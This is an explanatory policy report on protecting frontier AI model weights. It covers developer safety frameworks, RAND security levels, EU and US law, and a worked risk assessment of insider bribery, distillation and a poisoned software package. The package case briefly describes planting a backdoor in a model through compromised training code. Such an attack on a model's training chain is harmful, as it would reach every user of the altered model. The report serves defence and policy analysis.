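*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rule should work. A developer first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test result, and a measurable standard of protection that would keep the risk within that limit. If a model shows the sign and the developer can't meet the standard, the developer pauses development or release.

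The rule works badly if the developer starts preparing only when a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. SL3 takes six to 12 months to introduce, and open models may catch up in four to seven months. The weights would be under-protected for most or all of the period when a theft would add the most harm. The developer in this hypothetical example should therefore start preparing when it expects its next model to cross the threshold.

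Choosing S means choosing which attackers to stop, and the three leading developers have chosen differently. They revise their policies often, so the table lists the version of each policy it describes.

| Policy | Attackers covered | Attackers left out | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | SL2 for models that greatly help someone cause mass casualties, so opportunistic professionals; higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research | At SL2, syndicates, insiders and targeted state operations | The promised level against RAND's public list, but not whether the defences exist |
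| Anthropic, May 2025 | For its third safety level: criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and untargeted state attacks | States that specifically target the company, and sophisticated insiders | The list of attackers, but not whether they would fail |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None that it ties to a RAND level | None expressly | Very little, since Nevo found no commitment to concrete measures, benchmarks or processes |

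Anthropic replaced the version in the table in February 2026.

The required level of security should depend on the most capable thief who might pass the weights on, even if that thief would gain little from using them. Google DeepMind stops at SL2 on the grounds that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. But a syndicate that can steal them could sell copies to those people, even if it has no interest in biology itself.

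Outsiders also have trouble holding developers to these policies. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it will accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often leave it unclear whether a company has broken a promise.

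The scores cover risk management in general, so a low score doesn't prove weak security. They also measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored only 54%, but that is three times the median, so an unrealistic benchmark doesn't fully explain the low scores.

### What the law requires

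Two sets of rules have given these documents some legal weight. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice and sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as the code requires. Signatories also agree to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to adopt defences that match. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption applies the idea of counterfactual harm, since stealing such a model would add little to what a thief could already get.

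California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York modelled its RAISE Act on SB 53, and the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

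Both approaches let developers choose much of their own security. That makes sense while experts disagree about the right defences, but it can reward companies for being vague, because a regulator can enforce a detailed promise more easily than a promise of "appropriate" security. A fine of $1 million is also small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so the law probably influences developers more through publicity than through fines.

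### A full assessment of the invented developer

The hypothetical developer can now rate three attacks. It has just released the world's most capable model and so far has only basic defences. The assessor rates a yearly chance of at least 80% as high, 20% to 80% as moderate, 5% to 20% as low, and below 5% as very low.

In the bribery case, a criminal syndicate pays one of the 50 readers to copy the weights. The harm is very high, because the syndicate could sell a model with no safeguards. The syndicate starts with no access and needs OC3 capability to find and persuade a reader. RAND's score of 4 has a midpoint of 70%, and the reader then has a 50% chance of getting the file out. With one attempt a year:

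0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

In the package case, attackers take over an open-source project that the training code uses, then plant a backdoor in the model. The harm is high, since the backdoor reaches every user, but the developer can replace the model once someone finds it. The attackers need control of outside code and, for this example, OC3 capability. They have a 70% chance of compromising the package. Suppose they then have a 20% chance of altering the model unnoticed:

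0.7 × 0.2 = 14%

In the distillation case, a competitor uses thousands of accounts to collect answers and improve its own model. The attack needs only ordinary access, an OC3 or OC4 budget and the competitor's own training hardware. The harm is moderate, because the competitor narrows the developer's lead without getting a full copy of the model. After the campaigns of 2026, the assessor puts the chance at 95%.

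NIST's sample table then gives the risks.

| Attack | Harm | Starting access | Capability | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Very high | None, then a reader's | OC3 | Moderate (35%) | High |
| Distillation | Moderate | Accounts on the endpoint | OC3 or OC4, plus training hardware | High (95%) | Moderate |
| Poisoned package | High | Outside code | OC3 | Low (14%) | Low |

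Bribery comes first and the poisoned package last. The next table changes one assumption at a time to see whether that order holds.

| Changed assumption | Bribery | Distillation | Poisoned package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers can no longer copy the file easily, so their chance of getting it out falls to 5% | Low (3.5%) | Moderate | Low |
| Attackers who compromise the package alter the model 40% of the time instead of 20% | High | Moderate | Moderate (28%) |
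| A four-month open-model lag and a theft three months after release cut the harm of theft by one step | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

Only the first change moves bribery below distillation. The developer can make this change, since copy-resistant interfaces are part of SL3. If the developer will accept no risk above moderate, the bribery case alone requires SL3.

A state could push the requirement higher. Bribery scores 5 for OC5, with a midpoint of 90%. Suppose a leading intelligence service could help a bribed reader get the file out half the time despite SL3 defences. One such operation a year would have a 45% chance of success, so the risk would again be high. The developer would then need SL4 or SL5. If it can't reach that level in time, it has to accept the risk or avoid creating such dangerous weights.

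A higher security level helps much less against the other two attacks. SL3 limits how many requests one set of credentials can make, but distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments may need broader policies. For the poisoned package, SL3 adds an inventory of all software, and SL4 adds strict lists of permitted programs. RAND chose these defences to stop theft, so the developer also needs to check its training data and test the finished model for backdoors. A single required level therefore summarises well how strongly to guard the weights, but it doesn't measure the company's overall safety.

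### Why feasibility scores are not final probabilities

RAND's feasibility scores assume a target with only SL1 defences, so the 70% for bribery describes the invented developer only while its defences are basic. An assessor who kept using it after the developer introduced all 262 SL3 controls would get the same answer as before, and might conclude that the controls had achieved nothing. The score is a starting point to adjust for each defence:

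chance = chance against basic defences × share of attempts the new defences miss

If an insider threat programme catches half the bribery attempts, the 70% falls to 35%. With the lower 5% chance of getting the file out, the whole attack succeeds about 1.8% of the time. Multiplying the two reductions assumes they are independent, which may be too optimistic because an employee careful enough to hide a bribe may also know how to avoid the limits on copying.

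RAND's scores can show which defences to buy, but not how well they work once installed. Measuring the share of attempts that a defence misses requires tests at the developer itself.

### Three weaknesses of the method

Risk analysts have long criticised tables like NIST's because they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. It happens in the assessment above. Suppose moderate harm means a loss of $10 million to $100 million, and high harm means $100 million to $1 billion. If the backdoor would cost $800 million and the distillation $60 million, the expected losses are:

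poisoned package: 0.14 × $800 million = $112 million

distillation: 0.95 × $60 million = $57 million

The package is twice as large a risk as distillation, but the table rates the package low and distillation moderate. This happens because the table treats all losses within a band as equal, and the $800 million loss is near the top of its band.

Such tables are reasonable for sorting hundreds of risks quickly, because the dollar figures are guesses too and multiplying guesses gives a false sense of precision. That usual defence is weak for the few risks that decide the budget, so the assessor should also do the multiplication for those and look closely at any pair where the two methods disagree.

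A rating can also hide how little the assessor knows. The bribery estimate used single values, but each has a plausible range.

| Input | Low estimate | Value used | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | One every five years | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that the bribery works | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of getting the file out | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of theft in a year | 3% | 35% | 84% |

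The likelihood could be anything from very low to high, so the risk ranges from low to very high. It is best to show that full range in the table, rather than only "high", and to find out which input affects the result most. Here it is the number of attempts, for which the estimate spans a tenfold range. SL3 includes a programme for staff to report security risks, and reports of suspicious approaches would help the developer narrow that estimate.

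The most serious weakness is that completing a list of controls doesn't show that an attacker would fail. RAND warns that strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for gaps in another. A developer with 261 of the 262 controls could claim to be 99.6% complete, but if the missing control covers a forgotten copy of the weights, that gap may be enough for a thief to steal them. RAND's experts agreed more on which defences belong on the lists than on which contribute most to security. They disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to normal work. For the top two levels, opinions ranged from believing that SL3 would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

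RAND presents the levels as guidelines that should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. From SL3 upwards, its lists also include tests in which outside experts attack the developer's systems, and at SL4 these experts try to steal the weights.

Such tests are better evidence than a completed list, but they also have limits. If a test team fails in ten independent attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, because a team with that chance would fail all ten about 5% of the time. A commercial team may also lack a state's tools. Nevo therefore proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown flaws, physical intrusion and deception. Lists are still useful because an outsider can check a list more easily than judge a secret test. A developer that wants others to believe it has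 reached a security level should be able to show both a completed list and test results.

### Paying for security that rivals don't match

Each level costs more than the one below, and the measures that slow down research were the most controversial among RAND's experts. A company may therefore hesitate to pay for a higher level if its competitors don't. Nevo argues that the market won't solve this because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft or a planted backdoor, and because a company that invests heavily in security on its own may fall behind.

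Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a year.

| Who improves security | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% |
| One developer cuts its chance to 1% | 20% |
| All three cut theirs to 1% | 3% |

The developer that acts alone pays the full cost of improving its security but removes less than a third of the total risk. The public may gain even less, because a thief who finds one company well guarded can target another.

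Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each company waits for the others to improve their security, all three stay at 10%. The argument some people make for only matching rivals is also weaker when a company has a clear lead, because nobody can steal an equally good model elsewhere. In the months after the invented developer releases the best model in the world, its own security determines most of the risk.

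A common rule would remove much of the disadvantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require that any policy not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four options for AI.

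| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Developers must qualify to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| The industry certifies its own members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

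From case studies and interviews, Mitch and colleagues judged that the regimes they studied had more gaps in security when any of four elements was weak: leadership, requirements, checks or enforcement. California's law is strongest on publication, but a published framework is not much use as a requirement if nobody inspects the data centre.

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could limit innovation, keep small firms out and harm US competitiveness. They recommend strict, government-led rules if decision-makers think AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter ones if decision-makers take a more measured view. The required level of security thus depends on the same harm rating that started the assessment. A US law also can't bind a developer in China, so foreign rivals could avoid these requirements. This objection is weaker when the likely thief is a rival state, because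 a developer with poor security would then lose its lead to that state.

As a compromise, Nevo and the SL5 Task Force propose developing the buildings, chips and procedures now and deciding later whether to use them. This avoids most of the lost productivity until the security is needed. But construction still costs money, and a company still has to decide when to accept the restrictions while its competitors work without them.
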